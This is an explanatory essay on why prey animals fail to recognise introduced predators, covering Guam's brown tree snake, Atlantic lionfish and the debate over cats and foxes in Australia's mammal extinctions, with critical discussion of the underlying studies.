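The geckos may have defences even though they did not respond. They hide by day, when cats are less active, and they rely less on smell than skinks do. A test of where they hide could easily miss how they avoid predators.

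Birds can also adjust to introduced predators. Massaro, Starling-Windhof and colleagues (2008) found in *Introduced Mammalian Predators Induce Behavioural Changes in Parental Care* that New Zealand bellbirds behave differently at the nest where introduced mammals live. Small ground finches on Galápagos islands with introduced predators became warier and, according to the University of Cambridge, stayed that way for several generations after people removed the predators. Island animals therefore don't always lose their fear as quickly as the quolls did.

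Some island animals defend themselves more than their mainland relatives do. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (2024) describes one such population of rattlesnakes.

### Safe havens

Conservationists in Australia now use 75 islands and 32 fenced reserves as havens for threatened marsupials. These havens have saved several species from extinction, and populations in them often grow quickly. But the quolls show that a haven can make animals less suitable for release in 13 generations, which is little more than a decade for a species that breeds every year. Eradicating cats and foxes from the mainland would not solve this, because released animals would still face native predators and dingoes.

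Attempts to restore lost wariness may fail. Island quolls that Jolly and colleagues trained with live dingoes and dogs still did not avoid the smell of dingoes. Preventing the loss may be easier. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* (2024) suggests, from research on a small marsupial called the woylie, that keeping a native predator inside a haven could maintain the animals' wariness. The multipredator hypothesis suggests this would also help against other predators, although the evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. A predator could wipe out a small founding population, so managers may have to let the population grow before introducing the predator.

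## How did one snake empty Guam's forests of birds?

At the end of the Second World War, 12 native bird species lived in the forests of Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, and few animals hunted them. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, reconstructed the island's 1945 food web. Kingfishers ate small lizards, large geckos sometimes ate smaller ones, and monitor lizards took the occasional egg. No predator specialised in hunting in trees at night until people accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam soon afterwards. Ten of the 12 bird species have since disappeared from the island.

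### Two decades with little notice

The brown tree snake is a slender, mildly venomous climber from coastal Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species* (Rodda and Savidge, 2007) reports that it reached Guam around 1949, probably hidden in war equipment that salvagers shipped from the New Guinea area. A geneticist found no variation in the mitochondrial DNA of Guam's snakes, which passes only from mother to young, so they may all descend from one female. Inbreeding often weakens a population, but the University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) reports that these snakes have more genetic diversity than they appear to.

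Rodda and Savidge estimate that Guam had 2 million snakes by the early 1980s. Reaching that number from 2 snakes takes about 20 doublings, so the population must have doubled every 1.75 years on average over 35 years. Steady growth at that rate would have produced only about 5,500 snakes in the first 20 years, or one for every ten hectares of the island. Actual growth was less even, because the snakes spread outward from the harbour at roughly 2 kilometres a year. But the calculation helps explain why the public and biologists paid little attention to the snakes for two decades, especially since the snakes hide by day. Someone caught a snake at the northern tip of Guam in 1968, but people living there became aware of snakes only around 1982.

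By the 1960s, birds were disappearing from central and southern Guam. In the 1970s the island's wildlife agency stopped its surveys in the south because there were no native birds or bats left to count. The northern forests had lost most of their birds by the mid-1980s.

### Disease, pesticides and lost habitat

When the biologist Julie Savidge was preparing to study the decline in 1980, nobody knew the cause, according to Macmillan's textbook case study *Finding the missing birds of Guam*. No one had ever shown that a snake could wipe out an island's birds, and several other explanations were more familiar.

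Disease was one suspected cause of the decline. Savidge (1986), in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, looked for bacteria, viruses and parasites in native, introduced and domestic birds. She isolated no viruses, saw no parasites in the blood samples and found no sign of an epidemic in 105 carcasses. She then brought healthy birds from the US mainland and the nearby island of Saipan to places where native birds still lived. She exposed 106 of them to insects and other possible carriers of disease and shielded another 80. About a third received a drug that suppresses the immune system, which should have made even a mild infection easier to detect. Death rates in the exposed and shielded groups did not differ significantly. The experiment could not rule out an earlier epidemic in the south, but a disease still spreading north should have reached some of the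 exposed birds.

Pesticides were another possible cause. For several decades after the war, people sprayed large, unrecorded amounts of DDT and similar chemicals on Guam. Fritts and Rodda accept that this may have made some insect-eating birds rarer before about 1970. But contamination should have been falling by the 1980s, when most of the extinctions occurred, and no one has linked it to the loss of any species.

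Habitat loss explains the decline of Guam's wetland birds much better than the decline of its forest birds. The war and the military build-up that followed destroyed a great deal of habitat, but no forest bird species disappeared at that time, and most declined later, while the forest was growing back. Typhoons damage Guam's forests so often that few or no native animals depend on old, undisturbed forest.

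### Savidge's case against the snake

Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, asked residents across Guam when they had first noticed snakes, and found that the snake's spread matched the birds' retreat. Bird numbers had stayed fairly stable on nearby islands, which had all of Guam's bird predators except the snake.

She also set out funnel traps baited with birds. Snakes took many of the bait birds in areas where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild birds were stable. The trapping showed that snakes readily ate birds, but it is not fully independent of the first line of evidence, because both depend on where snakes were common. Snakes may also have been hungrier, and so easier to lure, where they had already eaten the wild birds.

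A third line of evidence came from mammals. Savidge set traps where other researchers had caught small mammals before the snakes arrived, and found 94% fewer in field habitats. Small mammals were still abundant in savanna, where snakes were rare. A predator that eats both birds and mammals could explain this pattern, but a bird disease could not.

Other birds disappeared from the south of Guam first, but the island swiftlet, which nests in caves, disappeared from the north first. Fritts and Rodda point out that swiftlets survived in the north until about 1980, when there were probably already more than 50 snakes per hectare there. The one large colony that remained in 1998 nested on a cave ceiling that seemed too smooth for snakes to climb.

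All this evidence is observational, because no one could repeat the invasion on a second island. Fritts and Rodda therefore checked each loss against nine criteria, such as whether the species also disappeared where there were no snakes. The pelagic gecko, for example, disappeared from Saipan and Tinian, which had introduced shrews but no established snakes, and survived on Rota, which had neither. Shrews therefore probably caused its decline on Guam too. But Fritts and Rodda concluded that the snake caused virtually all the declines and disappearances of forest birds.

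### How many birds, and how fast?

*Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (Wiles et al., 2003) used two sets of bird surveys, made in northern Guam between 1976 and 1998, to measure how fast bird species declined. Species that declined by at least 90% took an average of 8.9 years to do so along three roadside routes, but only 1.6 years in a 100-hectare patch of forest. Most species in the north collapsed between about 1976 and 1986.

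The smallest and most abundant birds disappeared first. The Guam rail, which is larger and lives longer, survived about ten years longer than the small birds in the same places. Wiles and colleagues found that the best predictor of survival was whether a species could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon. Birds that laid more eggs or had larger bodies also lasted longer, but large size only delayed extinction. That would make sense if snakes have trouble swallowing large adults but not their eggs and young, so the adults live on for years without replacing themselves.

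Published totals differ because they count different groups of birds. Rodda and Savidge say that the snake eliminated 10 of 12 forest species and 13 of 22 native breeding species. The 13 are the 10 forest species plus three seabirds that no longer breed on Guam. The National Research Council's *The Scientific Bases for Preservation of the Mariana Crow* (1997) says that another four of the 22 species disappeared for reasons that cannot be tied to the snake, which leaves 18. Wiles and colleagues began with 25 resident species, 18 native and 7 introduced, and concluded that snakes severely affected 22 of them. Some counts from the 1990s list only nine lost forest species because a few Mariana crows still lived on Guam then.

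### Were the birds naive?

Fritts and Rodda thought the lack of shared history between the snake and its prey was probably a major reason the losses were so severe. They noted that almost every native species disappeared or nearly did, while no introduced species is known to have died out.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. The National Research Council judged that snakes had probably reduced the populations of at least four of the eight introduced bird species, and that wild jungle fowl were probably extinct on Guam. The introduced birds that did best mostly live in towns or grassland, where they are partly protected from snakes. They may have survived because of this habitat, whether or not they recognised snakes as dangerous.

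The green anole, an introduced lizard, is another complication because it comes from the southeastern United States, where there are climbing snakes, and so should have been better prepared than Guam's native lizards. But when biologists sampled one northern site in 1985, anoles made up 52% of the lizards snakes had eaten and only 4% of those the biologists collected. No one has found anoles there since. Unlike Guam's native lizards, anoles sleep at the ends of branches, where brown tree snakes search at night.

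By 1998, researchers had tested the defences of only two of Guam's animal species, both geckos. Fritts and Rodda describe an experiment in which a researcher simulated a predator's approach at night. The native mourning gecko fled 37% of the time, and the house gecko, which people probably brought to Guam in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time. Yet the mourning gecko is one of the few native animals still found throughout Guam. It may have survived, despite being poor at avoiding predators, because it is too small to interest any but the youngest snakes.

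No one seems to have tested whether Guam's forest birds recognised the snake as a predator before most of the birds were gone. The closest evidence comes from Hawaii, which also has no native land snakes. Cummins, Theimer and Paxton (2020), in *Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds*, held a rubber snake, a stuffed rat or a bare branch near birds' nests and recorded the parents' calls and movements for five minutes. Birds found only in Hawaii were more agitated by the rat than by the branch, but did not react to the snake. Rats have lived in Hawaii for about 1,000 years, so these birds may have learned or evolved to recognise them.

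The same experiment included two introduced species. The red-billed leiothrix reacted to the snake as strongly as to the rat, even after about 90 years without snakes, but the Japanese white-eye apparently no longer recognised snakes. The experiment suggests that Guam's birds could have been naive too, but its native sample was only 22 nests from four species, which the researchers had to analyse together.

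### Hunting in the dark

Recognising the snake might not have helped Guam's birds much. Most songbirds cannot fly safely after dark, and eggs and nestlings cannot escape at all. Brown tree snakes can strike accurately in total darkness and reach almost any nest or roost. The birds may therefore have been at the third level of naivety, where even an appropriate response fails. They could still have been naive in the broader sense, because birds that had evolved with such a snake might have nested in safer places.

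The two remaining forest birds breed where snakes have trouble reaching them. Swiftlets use caves, and Micronesian starlings nest and roost in built-up areas. There is no evidence that either species recognises snakes better than the lost species did.

Evolving alongside the snake does not fully protect birds either. The National Research Council describes a study in Australia in which nestlings of a nectar-eating bird disappeared between dusk and dawn, but only half as often in the coolest months, when brown tree snakes are least active. The snakes may do less damage in their native range mainly because there are fewer of them. On Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, researchers saw brown tree snakes at 5% of the rate they did on Guam. If losses rise in proportion to the number of snakes, a bird on Guam would have to be 20 times better at surviving each encounter than one on Malaita to lose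 the same number of young.

### Why the snakes did not run out of food

Young brown tree snakes eat only lizards, and a shortage of small prey seems to keep the snake's numbers low in its native range. Small tropical islands often have far more lizards. Fritts and Rodda compared published counts and found an average of 16.3 kilograms of lizards and frogs per hectare on oceanic islands and 0.63 kilograms on tropical mainlands. At its peak around 1985, the snake population in northern Guam reached about 100 per hectare, compared with an average of around 2 for other large snakes.

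A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines as that prey becomes rare, which gives the remaining prey a better chance of survival. On Guam, the snakes survived on lizards and introduced rats while they wiped out the birds. Ecologists estimated in 1995 that forested areas still had nearly 400 lizards for every snake. One introduced lizard, the curious skink, had about five times as much biomass per hectare as the snakes.

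When larger prey disappeared, many adult snakes starved, and by the mid-1990s the population had fallen to about half its peak. The survivors hunted more on the ground and in daylight, when skinks are active. But snakes that live mainly on skinks still eat eggs and nestlings when they find them, so the snakes' decline gave the remaining birds little relief.

Fritts and Rodda concluded that the snake could not have become so numerous without introduced prey that could withstand its predation. With so many snakes sustained by this other food, birds encountered them far more often, and the birds' naivety may have made each encounter deadlier. Because the birds were naive and other prey was abundant across Guam, there is no good way to work out how much each factor contributed.

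### Seeds, spiders and power cuts

The snake also harmed Guam's bats and eliminated or reduced several lizard species. It climbs power lines and, as of 2007, was causing a power cut about every other day. The loss of birds has a less obvious effect on the forest itself, because about 70% of Guam's tree species rely on birds to spread their seeds.

Elizabeth Wandrag and Haldre Rogers report in an article for Island Conservation (2017) that about 95% of the seeds of two common trees on Guam land directly beneath the parent, compared with less than 40% on nearby islands that have birds. On Saipan, seeds that land farther from the parent are five times more likely to survive. Passing through a bird also makes a seed two to four times more likely to germinate. The researchers estimate that losing the birds has cut the number of new seedlings by 61% to 92%. The article applies this range to bird-dispersed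 trees in general, but according to Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam*, the range comes from calculations for two species.

When a large tree falls, light reaches the forest floor and many seedlings grow in the gap. Wandrag and Rogers found about twice as many seedling species in these gaps on Saipan and Rota, which have birds, as on Guam. Fast-growing trees that specialise in gaps were present in every gap they studied on Saipan and Rota, but in very few on Guam. Introduced deer and pigs also affect Guam's plants, and because only one of these islands has lost its birds, it is hard to separate the effects of these animals completely from those of bird loss.

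Birds also eat spiders and compete with them for insects. Scientific American's *Avian Silence* reports from Rogers's early work that spiders were 40 times more abundant on Guam than on neighbouring islands. The survey that Rogers and colleagues published in 2012 found this difference in the wet season, but only a 2.3-fold difference in the dry season. On islands with birds, some spiders often add conspicuous bands of silk to their webs, presumably so that birds do not fly into them, but on Guam they now do this less often.

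### Suppressing the snake and returning the birds

Guam has had more success keeping its snakes from spreading than reducing their numbers. Inspectors use traps and trained dogs to search outgoing cargo, and in tests the dog teams found 60% to 90% of the snakes researchers had planted.

In the forest, the main large-scale method is poison. Helicopters drop dead mice that each contain 80 milligrams of paracetamol, a painkiller that is lethal to brown tree snakes, and the bait catches in the treetops. In one study, 11 of 30 snakes fitted with radio transmitters died during the treatment, according to *Guam fights its invasive brown tree snakes by dropping dead mice* (2026). At that rate, the drops would have to be repeated often, because the surviving snakes still have plenty of lizards to eat.

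Killing snakes does not necessarily save birds. Kastner (2024), in *Ecology and conservation of the Såli (Micronesian Starling, Aplonis opaca)*, compared the survival of young starlings before and after snake control, and in areas with and without it, and found that control made no detectable difference. One reason may be that small snakes are more dangerous than biologists had assumed. The team tracked about 400 young starlings with radio transmitters, and Virginia Tech (2024) reports that snakes left about half of the birds they killed uneaten. Many of these birds were too big for the snakes to swallow, so a control programme that removes only snakes large enough to eat a starling will miss some that can kill one.

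Young starlings survived better the farther their nests were from the forest, although pairs nesting near the forest tried to breed more often. In *Pervasive impacts of invasive brown treesnakes drive low fledgling survival* (2019), Pollock, Savidge and colleagues had already recommended placing nest boxes farther from the forest and controlling predators in towns.

The Guam kingfisher survived only in captivity for nearly 40 years. Conservationists have now released some on Palmyra Atoll, about 1,600 kilometres south of Hawaii, and The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* reports that they are breeding there. Villellas (2026), in *One of fewer than 130 Guam kingfishers left on Earth*, reports that fewer than 130 kingfishers existed in November 2026, when a zoo in Oregon was preparing to send another bird to the atoll. Palmyra is safe for them because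 it has no snakes, but kingfishers raised there will therefore have no experience of snakes if conservationists ever return them to Guam.

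## Do Atlantic and Caribbean reef fish fail to recognise lionfish?

Lionfish are striped, venomous predators from the coral reefs of the Indian and Pacific oceans. Two closely related species now live in the western Atlantic, probably because people released them from aquariums in Florida. Unlike Guam's forest birds, many of the lionfish's prey species are still common, so biologists have been able to test whether these species recognise lionfish as predators.

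*Ongoing removals of invasive lionfish in Honduras* dates the first report of a lionfish off Florida to 1985. Lionfish reached the Bahamas in the early 2000s and had spread throughout the Caribbean about a decade later. They can be up to 15 times as dense in the Atlantic as in the Pacific.

A lionfish stalks its prey slowly, spreads its oversized fins to corner it, and strikes fast. Before striking, it sometimes squirts jets of water at the prey, possibly confusing it. The lionfish's stripes and feathery fins may also make it hard to recognise as a fish. The Caribbean has a few native relatives of the lionfish, but they are rare, lack these fins and do not hover in open water, so they probably give prey little useful experience.

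Cox and Lima expected naivety to be uncommon in the sea because ocean life is well connected. But land has separated the tropical Atlantic from the Pacific for about 3 million years. *Ignorance is not bliss* also cites evidence that naivety is particularly common in fishes.

### Damage to native fish

Albins and Hixon (2008), in *Invasive Indo-Pacific lionfish Pterois volitans reduce recruitment of Atlantic coral-reef fishes*, measured how lionfish affect recruitment, the addition of young fish to a reef. They used 20 small reefs in the Bahamas, each a patch of transplanted coral or concrete blocks covering 1 to 3 square metres, and put one lionfish on each of ten reefs and none on the other ten. Over five weeks, the reefs with a lionfish gained an average of 28 fewer small fish (79% fewer) than the reefs without. The 95% range, from 2 to 54 fewer fish, excludes zero but leaves the size of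 the effect uncertain. The reefs without lionfish started with more native predators and aggressive damselfish, which also reduce recruitment, so this imbalance probably did not cause the difference.

In *Invasive Lionfish Drive Atlantic Coral Reef Fish Declines*, Green, Akins and colleagues (2012) surveyed nine natural reefs in the Bahamas in 2008 and again in 2010. Over those two years, the total weight of the 42 fish species that lionfish ate there fell by 65%. The researchers had no lionfish-free reefs for comparison, so they looked for other causes. It was unlikely that fewer young fish were arriving in general, because populations of small gobies that lionfish do not eat held steady. Native predators of similar size and diet had become rarer, so they were not the cause, and no one had reported a disease outbreak.

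Lionfish do not always cause such losses. Hackerott and colleagues surveyed 16 reefs along 250 kilometres of the Belize Barrier Reef before and after lionfish arrived, and found no measurable change in the number or variety of small fish (*Invasive lionfish had no measurable effect on prey fish community structure*, 2017). They suggested that Belize may have had too few lionfish for an effect to show, and criticised the earlier experiments for using unnaturally high densities. One lionfish on a 3-square-metre reef is equivalent to more than 3,000 per hectare, while the densest Caribbean populations reach about 400 per hectare. However, an isolated patch of reef is not directly comparable with a continuous reef.

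Albins, Hixon and Green were among the scientists who disputed this criticism. In *Resolving differences in observed impacts of invasive lionfish* (Ingeman, Albins and colleagues, 2017), they warned that managers might wrongly conclude that lionfish need no control. The Belize surveys do not disprove the losses in the Bahamas, but they make it unsafe to assume similar losses across the Caribbean.

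### How close prey come to a lionfish

Lionfish could do this much damage even if their prey recognised them, so Anton, Cure and colleagues (2016), in *Prey naiveté to invasive lionfish Pterois volitans on Caribbean coral reefs*, measured how close prey came to lionfish and to other fish. In the Bahamas, they put three young white grunts, which lionfish eat, at one end of a cage and a larger fish at the other, with mesh between them. They filmed each group for two minutes and recorded the shortest distance between a grunt and the larger fish's mouth.

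At their closest, the grunts came 42% nearer to a lionfish than to a Nassau grouper, a native predator, and about as near as they came to a wrasse that eats only invertebrates. In a second experiment with four native predators, the grunts came 35% to 49% closer to lionfish than to three of them. The difference for the fourth, the yellowtail snapper, was 27% and not statistically significant. Each experiment had only seven repeats, but their results were similar.

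The results were less clear for fish swimming freely on the reef. Five other prey species kept 25% to 30% farther from two native groupers than from lionfish. But the same species came 39% closer to the harmless wrasse than to lionfish, although the wrasse moved around more, which made distances to it harder to judge. If that difference is real, these fish treated lionfish as less dangerous than groupers, but not as harmless.

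Keeping only a short distance from lionfish may also be sensible if lionfish have a short reach. Anton and colleagues raised this objection themselves, since nobody had measured how far a lionfish can strike effectively. But the water jets visibly reach up to 9.6 centimetres, and some of the Atlantic fish came within 5 centimetres of a lionfish's mouth, so at least those fish were probably in danger.

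*Homing decisions reveal lack of risk perception by Caribbean damselfish* describes a test without cages, in which researchers moved bicolor damselfish away from their territories and recorded whether they swam home. Damselfish released more than about 2 metres away were unlikely to return when a model black grouper was present. With a model lionfish, they behaved as they did with a model of a harmless grunt or with no model.

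This is good evidence that the sight of a lionfish did not deter them. But a model does not move or smell like a live lionfish. The damselfish may also have recognised the predator but judged it a minor threat over open sand, where it has little cover for stalking. That would still be a misjudgement, but not a failure to recognise a predator.

### Species that do respond

Some native fish react to lionfish in some ways. Anton and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Marsh-Hunkin and others on two species of goby. In more than half of the behaviours measured, the gobies reacted to a lionfish much as they did to a Nassau grouper. A 2014 study by Black and others found that male beaugregory damselfish came closer to lionfish than to a native predator only when they were with females. A male that retreats from a female may risk losing a mate, so he may then retreat only from the predator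 that seems more dangerous.

Whether fish appear to recognise lionfish also depends on which behaviour is measured. In one aquarium experiment, young striped parrotfish hid less and foraged in slightly larger groups when a grouper threatened them. When the threat was a lionfish, they took half as many bites of food, possibly because they were watching it. A study that measured only hiding or grouping would have missed the response to the lionfish.

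Responding to lionfish may not be enough to protect a fish. The bridled goby, one of the two gobies in the 2013 experiment, was also the species that lost the most young fish in Albins and Hixon's experiment. Reefs with a lionfish gained 63% fewer bridled gobies than reefs without one. The gobies may therefore be at the third level of naivety, where an appropriate response fails, although very young gobies might not respond as older ones do.

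### Are lionfish hard for any fish to detect?

If lionfish also go unrecognised in the Pacific, a lack of shared history cannot fully explain why Atlantic fish fail to avoid them. In *Ultimate Predators*, Lönnstedt and McCormick (2013) reported that lionfish do go unrecognised on the Great Barrier Reef. They exposed young blue-green chromis, a common damselfish, to the sight and smell of a predator together with chemicals from the skin of injured chromis. Damselfish normally learn from one such exposure that a predator is dangerous.

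The training worked for a native rockcod. Trained fish hid more and fed less when they saw or smelled one, and over 48 hours rockcod ate 33% of them, compared with 94% of untrained fish. But neither trained nor untrained fish reacted to a red lionfish, the species found in the Bahamas, and lionfish ate all of them within 24 hours. The researchers proposed that the lionfish's shape and stripes disguise it, and that its smell either makes it seem harmless or blends into the background.

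There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Lönnstedt later co-wrote a paper on fish and microplastics that *Science* decided to retract after an expert review in Sweden found both authors guilty of scientific dishonesty (Retraction Watch, *“Remarkable” it was ever accepted, says report*, 2017). Later in 2017, Uppsala University found that the two had intentionally fabricated data.

James Cook University in Australia, where Lönnstedt had done the lionfish research, then commissioned an inquiry into her earlier work. University officials had noticed that the animal ethics permit quoted for the lionfish study did not cover lionfish. Rix, Gillanders and colleagues (2020), in *Report of the Independent External Research Misconduct Inquiry*, found breaches of the university's rules on permits and data storage, and inadequate reporting of data in several papers, but no misconduct. In April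 2026, the PubMed Central copy of the lionfish paper carried no correction, expression of concern or retraction. The paper's findings still need confirmation from researchers who had no part in the study.

The closest study to a replication comes from the same university and shares an author. McCormick and Allan (2016), in *Lionfish misidentification circumvents an optimized escape response by prey*, trained another species, the whitetail damselfish, in much the same way. They then exposed each fish to the sight or smell of a predator before dropping a weight into the water to startle the fish. Fish forewarned of a rockcod reacted sooner and swam faster. Fish forewarned of a lionfish escaped no better than those that had seen or smelled a harmless butterflyfish, but they moved somewhat faster and farther than fish given no cue. They had apparently noticed the lionfish without treating it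 as a predator.

Other evidence suggests that experience with lionfish does help. Anton and colleagues repeated their cage experiment on Guam, where lionfish are native, using different prey species from the same three families. Atlantic fish came 35% closer to lionfish than Pacific fish did. Among free-swimming fish the difference was 27%, and no fish observed on Guam came within 25 centimetres of a lionfish's mouth. One of the species on Guam was the blue-green chromis, which had shown no reaction on the Great Barrier Reef.

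The two results for this species may be compatible. The chromis on the Great Barrier Reef were newly settled fish about 13 millimetres long that had received one lesson about lionfish. Those in the Guam cages were about 5 centimetres long and came from reefs where they could have met lionfish many times. Chromis may need repeated encounters to learn to recognise lionfish. However, Anton and colleagues tested no other native predator on Guam, so the fish there may instead keep farther away from all large fish.

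A comparison in the Mediterranean avoids some of these problems because the prey all lived in the same place. Lionfish have lived around Cyprus since about 2012, alongside native fish and species that came through the Suez Canal from the Red Sea, where lionfish are native. D'Agostino, Jimenez and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural traits and feeding ecology of Mediterranean lionfish*, watched lionfish hunt and found that the native fish were more naive than the Red Sea species. The native damselfish was the most naive species, and lionfish hunted it more than any other.

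If lionfish escaped the notice of all prey equally, the origin of the prey should not matter. The results from Cyprus and Guam together therefore make it unlikely that camouflage is the whole explanation, although Cyprus has a different species of lionfish from the Bahamas, and its native and Red Sea fish may also differ in where they live or how they feed. Lionfish are probably hard to recognise everywhere, and harder for prey with no history of living with them.

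### Have prey become warier?

The grunts in the 2009 cage experiments came from reefs that lionfish had reached only about four years earlier. Berchtold and Côté tested young striped parrotfish in 2015, about a decade after lionfish became established in their part of the Bahamas. They collected fish from two reefs with many predators, including lionfish, and two with few. *Effect of early exposure to predation on risk perception and survival* (Berchtold and Côté, 2020) reports that the parrotfish froze or moved away when they saw or smelled a Nassau grouper, but not when they saw or smelled a lionfish.

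Parrotfish from reefs with many predators were nevertheless more cautious in general. According to Scientific American's *Shyness Helps Parrotfish Survive Invasive Predators*, they were wary even of an empty tank and a squirt of plain seawater. The researchers then put the parrotfish in tanks with a hungry lionfish for up to two hours, and lionfish ate 57% of them. More of the fish from reefs with many predators survived, and the survivors tended to be those that had stayed still longest in the earlier tests. General wariness therefore protected them from a predator they did not recognise.

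Berchtold and Côté suggest that lionfish may be making prey populations shyer by eating the boldest fish. The experiment does not establish this, because young fish could also have become cautious through experience, and the high-risk reefs had many native predators as well as lionfish. With only two reefs of each kind, some other difference between them could also explain the shyness.

Shyer prey could be harder for both lionfish and native predators to catch. Côté speculated that shyer prey might help explain why lionfish numbers had recently fallen in the northern Caribbean, but nobody has shown a connection. Ten years is a short time for recognition to evolve, so parrotfish may still come to recognise lionfish.

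## Did foxes and cats cause Australia's mammal extinctions?

About 40 Australian mammal species, including the desert bandicoot and the lesser bilby, have died out since Britain colonised the continent in 1788. Most conservation scientists blame two introduced predators, the domestic cat and the red fox. Biologists can still test how Atlantic fish react to lionfish, but they can no longer test how these extinct mammals would react to cats and foxes. In 2025 two ecologists argued that the evidence for blaming the two predators was weak, and in January 2026 a group of 26 researchers published a reply.

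The reply, *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (Woinarski, Legge and colleagues, 2026), reports that more than a third of the world's 113 modern mammal extinctions were in Australia. *Ongoing unraveling of a continental fauna* (Woinarski, Burbidge and Harrison, 2015) had counted only 30 extinct Australian species. The list has grown partly because researchers have since identified more extinct species from old specimens and bones. By comparison, mainland North America has lost one land mammal, the sea mink, since Europeans settled there. Many of Australia's losses were in deserts, far from farms and towns, so habitat loss and hunting explain them less well than they explain extinctions elsewhere.

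Woinarski and colleagues attribute nine of the 40 extinctions to factors other than cats and foxes. The thylacine, for example, died out because of hunting or disease, and the sea flooded the island home of a small rodent called the Bramble Cay melomys. The nine also include the dusky flying-fox, although the researchers call the cause of its extinction obscure.

### The case against cats and foxes

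British settlers brought cats in 1788, and by the 1890s feral cats lived across the whole continent. Foxes spread from releases in the 1870s and now occupy about 70% of Australia, but not the tropical north or Tasmania.

Most of the mammals that declined were the right size for foxes and cats to hunt. *Distinctive diets of eutherian predators in Australia* (2022) gives the "critical weight range" for ground-living mammals as 35 grams to 5.5 kilograms, roughly from a large mouse to a large pet cat. In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren (2025) otherwise doubt the evidence against these predators, but they call this pattern the most compelling part of it and know of no competing explanation. However, *Correlates of Recent Declines of Rodents in Northern and Southern Australia* (2015) found that body mass did not predict decline in Australian rodents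 as a whole, though it was associated with decline among southern rodents of open habitats.

Several species disappeared from the mainland but survive on islands that cats and foxes never reached. Woinarski and colleagues compare four pairs of related species. In each pair, the species that had an island population survives and the other is extinct. For example, the greater stick-nest rat had a population on the Franklin Islands, but the lesser stick-nest rat had no island population. The other pairs are bettongs (small relatives of kangaroos), bandicoots and hare-wallabies. Cats and foxes invaded the mainland ranges of all eight species, while other threats varied from place to place.

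These pairs show that islands protected mammals but not what the threat was, since an island without cats may also have no rabbits, livestock or new diseases. Islands that cats reached later are more informative. People released cats on St Francis Island to get rid of a bettong that came into the homestead for scraps, and the bettong died out. But cats may not always make matters worse. Research reported by The Columbian in 2013 suggests that cats and foxes on Australian islands keep down black rats, which also harm native mammals.

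The rest of the standard case comes from conservation work. In Western Australia, rock-wallabies and other mammals recovered after managers began poisoning foxes. Reintroductions of threatened species almost always fail where cats or foxes are still common, but most succeed on islands and in fenced reserves without these predators.

### What Wallach and Lundgren found

Wallach and Lundgren asked whether the evidence justified other scientists' confidence that cats and foxes caused the extinctions, but did not try to prove that the animals were harmless. They found that all seven earlier reviews of the subject relied on expert opinion.

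They first compared the last records of 164 local populations, from 52 species, with maps of when cats and foxes arrived. For 31% of the populations, the records did not confirm that the predator arrived before the population was lost. The share was 44% for losses blamed on foxes and 20% for losses blamed on cats, but these figures include populations whose last record could fall before or after the predator arrived. Only 1% of the losses blamed on cats clearly happened before cats arrived, compared with 35% for foxes.

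Wallach and Lundgren then found 331 studies on threatened species that are still alive. Many of these only show that cats or foxes eat a species, not that they reduce its numbers, so Wallach and Lundgren looked for studies with data on both predator and prey populations. For 76% of the species whose decline experts blame on foxes, and 80% of those blamed on cats, they found no such study that supported the claim.

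A lack of studies does not show that foxes and cats are harmless. Among the best-designed studies, 73% of those on foxes supported the hypothesis, but only 45% of those on cats did. Wallach and Lundgren accept that there is reasonable evidence implicating cats in one case, the brush-tailed rabbit-rat on the Tiwi Islands.

Finally, they pooled 45 correlations between the abundance of predators and of 14 threatened mammals. A correlation of −1 means that prey always become scarcer in step with rising predator numbers, and 0 means no relationship. Converted to this scale, the average for foxes was −0.41 (95% range −0.62 to −0.13). The average for cats was 0.24, which did not differ reliably from zero. The fox result came from comparisons between places. Comparisons over time showed no reliable correlation, but their range (−0.67 to 0.45) is too wide to show that the two kinds of comparison differ.

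Wallach and Lundgren concluded that nobody knows what caused the extinctions.

### Did the predators arrive first?

Woinarski and colleagues object that a species may have survived for some time after its last record. Few collectors visited the deserts, and some species were hardly ever recorded. The desert bettong, for example, is known from a single specimen collected in 1933. Cats and foxes probably also lived in remote areas for some time before anyone recorded them. Both problems make extinctions look too early relative to the predators' arrival, so the true share of populations lost before foxes came is probably below 35%. Wallach and Lundgren cite the banded hare-wallaby, last recorded on the mainland 4 to 30 years before foxes arrived, but a gap that short could easily be due to a lack of collectors.

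This objection is sound, but Wallach and Lundgren had largely accepted it. They wrote that the records cannot rule out cats and foxes as a cause, even where a species was last recorded before the predators arrived. The reply therefore wrongly presents them as concluding that cats and foxes could not have caused those losses.

Aboriginal people who lived through the declines often remember species surviving long after the last specimen was collected. Only 9 of the 178 entries in Wallach and Lundgren's data came from such testimony. This may be partly because they analysed only records that their sources treated as confirmed, such as remains, and left out unconfirmed sightings. They used very little Indigenous knowledge, but *Cats and foxes did it* (2026), a Biodiversity Council press release about the reply, is wrong to claim that they ignored it.

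Early naturalists also described rapid losses. In 1919, the museum collector Charles Hoy wrote from Tamworth, New South Wales, that wallabies had overrun the district until about three years earlier, and that two species had disappeared soon after foxes came. Witnesses like Hoy can date a disappearance fairly well but are less reliable about its cause.

Woinarski and colleagues also reanalysed Wallach and Lundgren's dates. They report that every valid last record falls after cats arrived, and that the only two earlier records were undated bones to which Wallach and Lundgren had assigned dates of 1788 and 1789. The disagreement is mostly over how to treat uncertainty. The reply's graph uses the earliest date cats could have reached each place, so the records that Wallach and Lundgren called uncertain count as later than the cats' arrival.

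The reply's statistical model is more convincing because it allows for the full range of possible dates. On average, it puts the last record 41 years after cats arrived, with a 95% range of 35 to 48 years. For foxes the average is 4 years after, but the range runs from 2.5 years before to 11 years after. Woinarski, Ritchie and colleagues accept in their plain-language article, *Yes, feral cats and foxes really have driven many Australian mammals*, that the picture is less clear for foxes.

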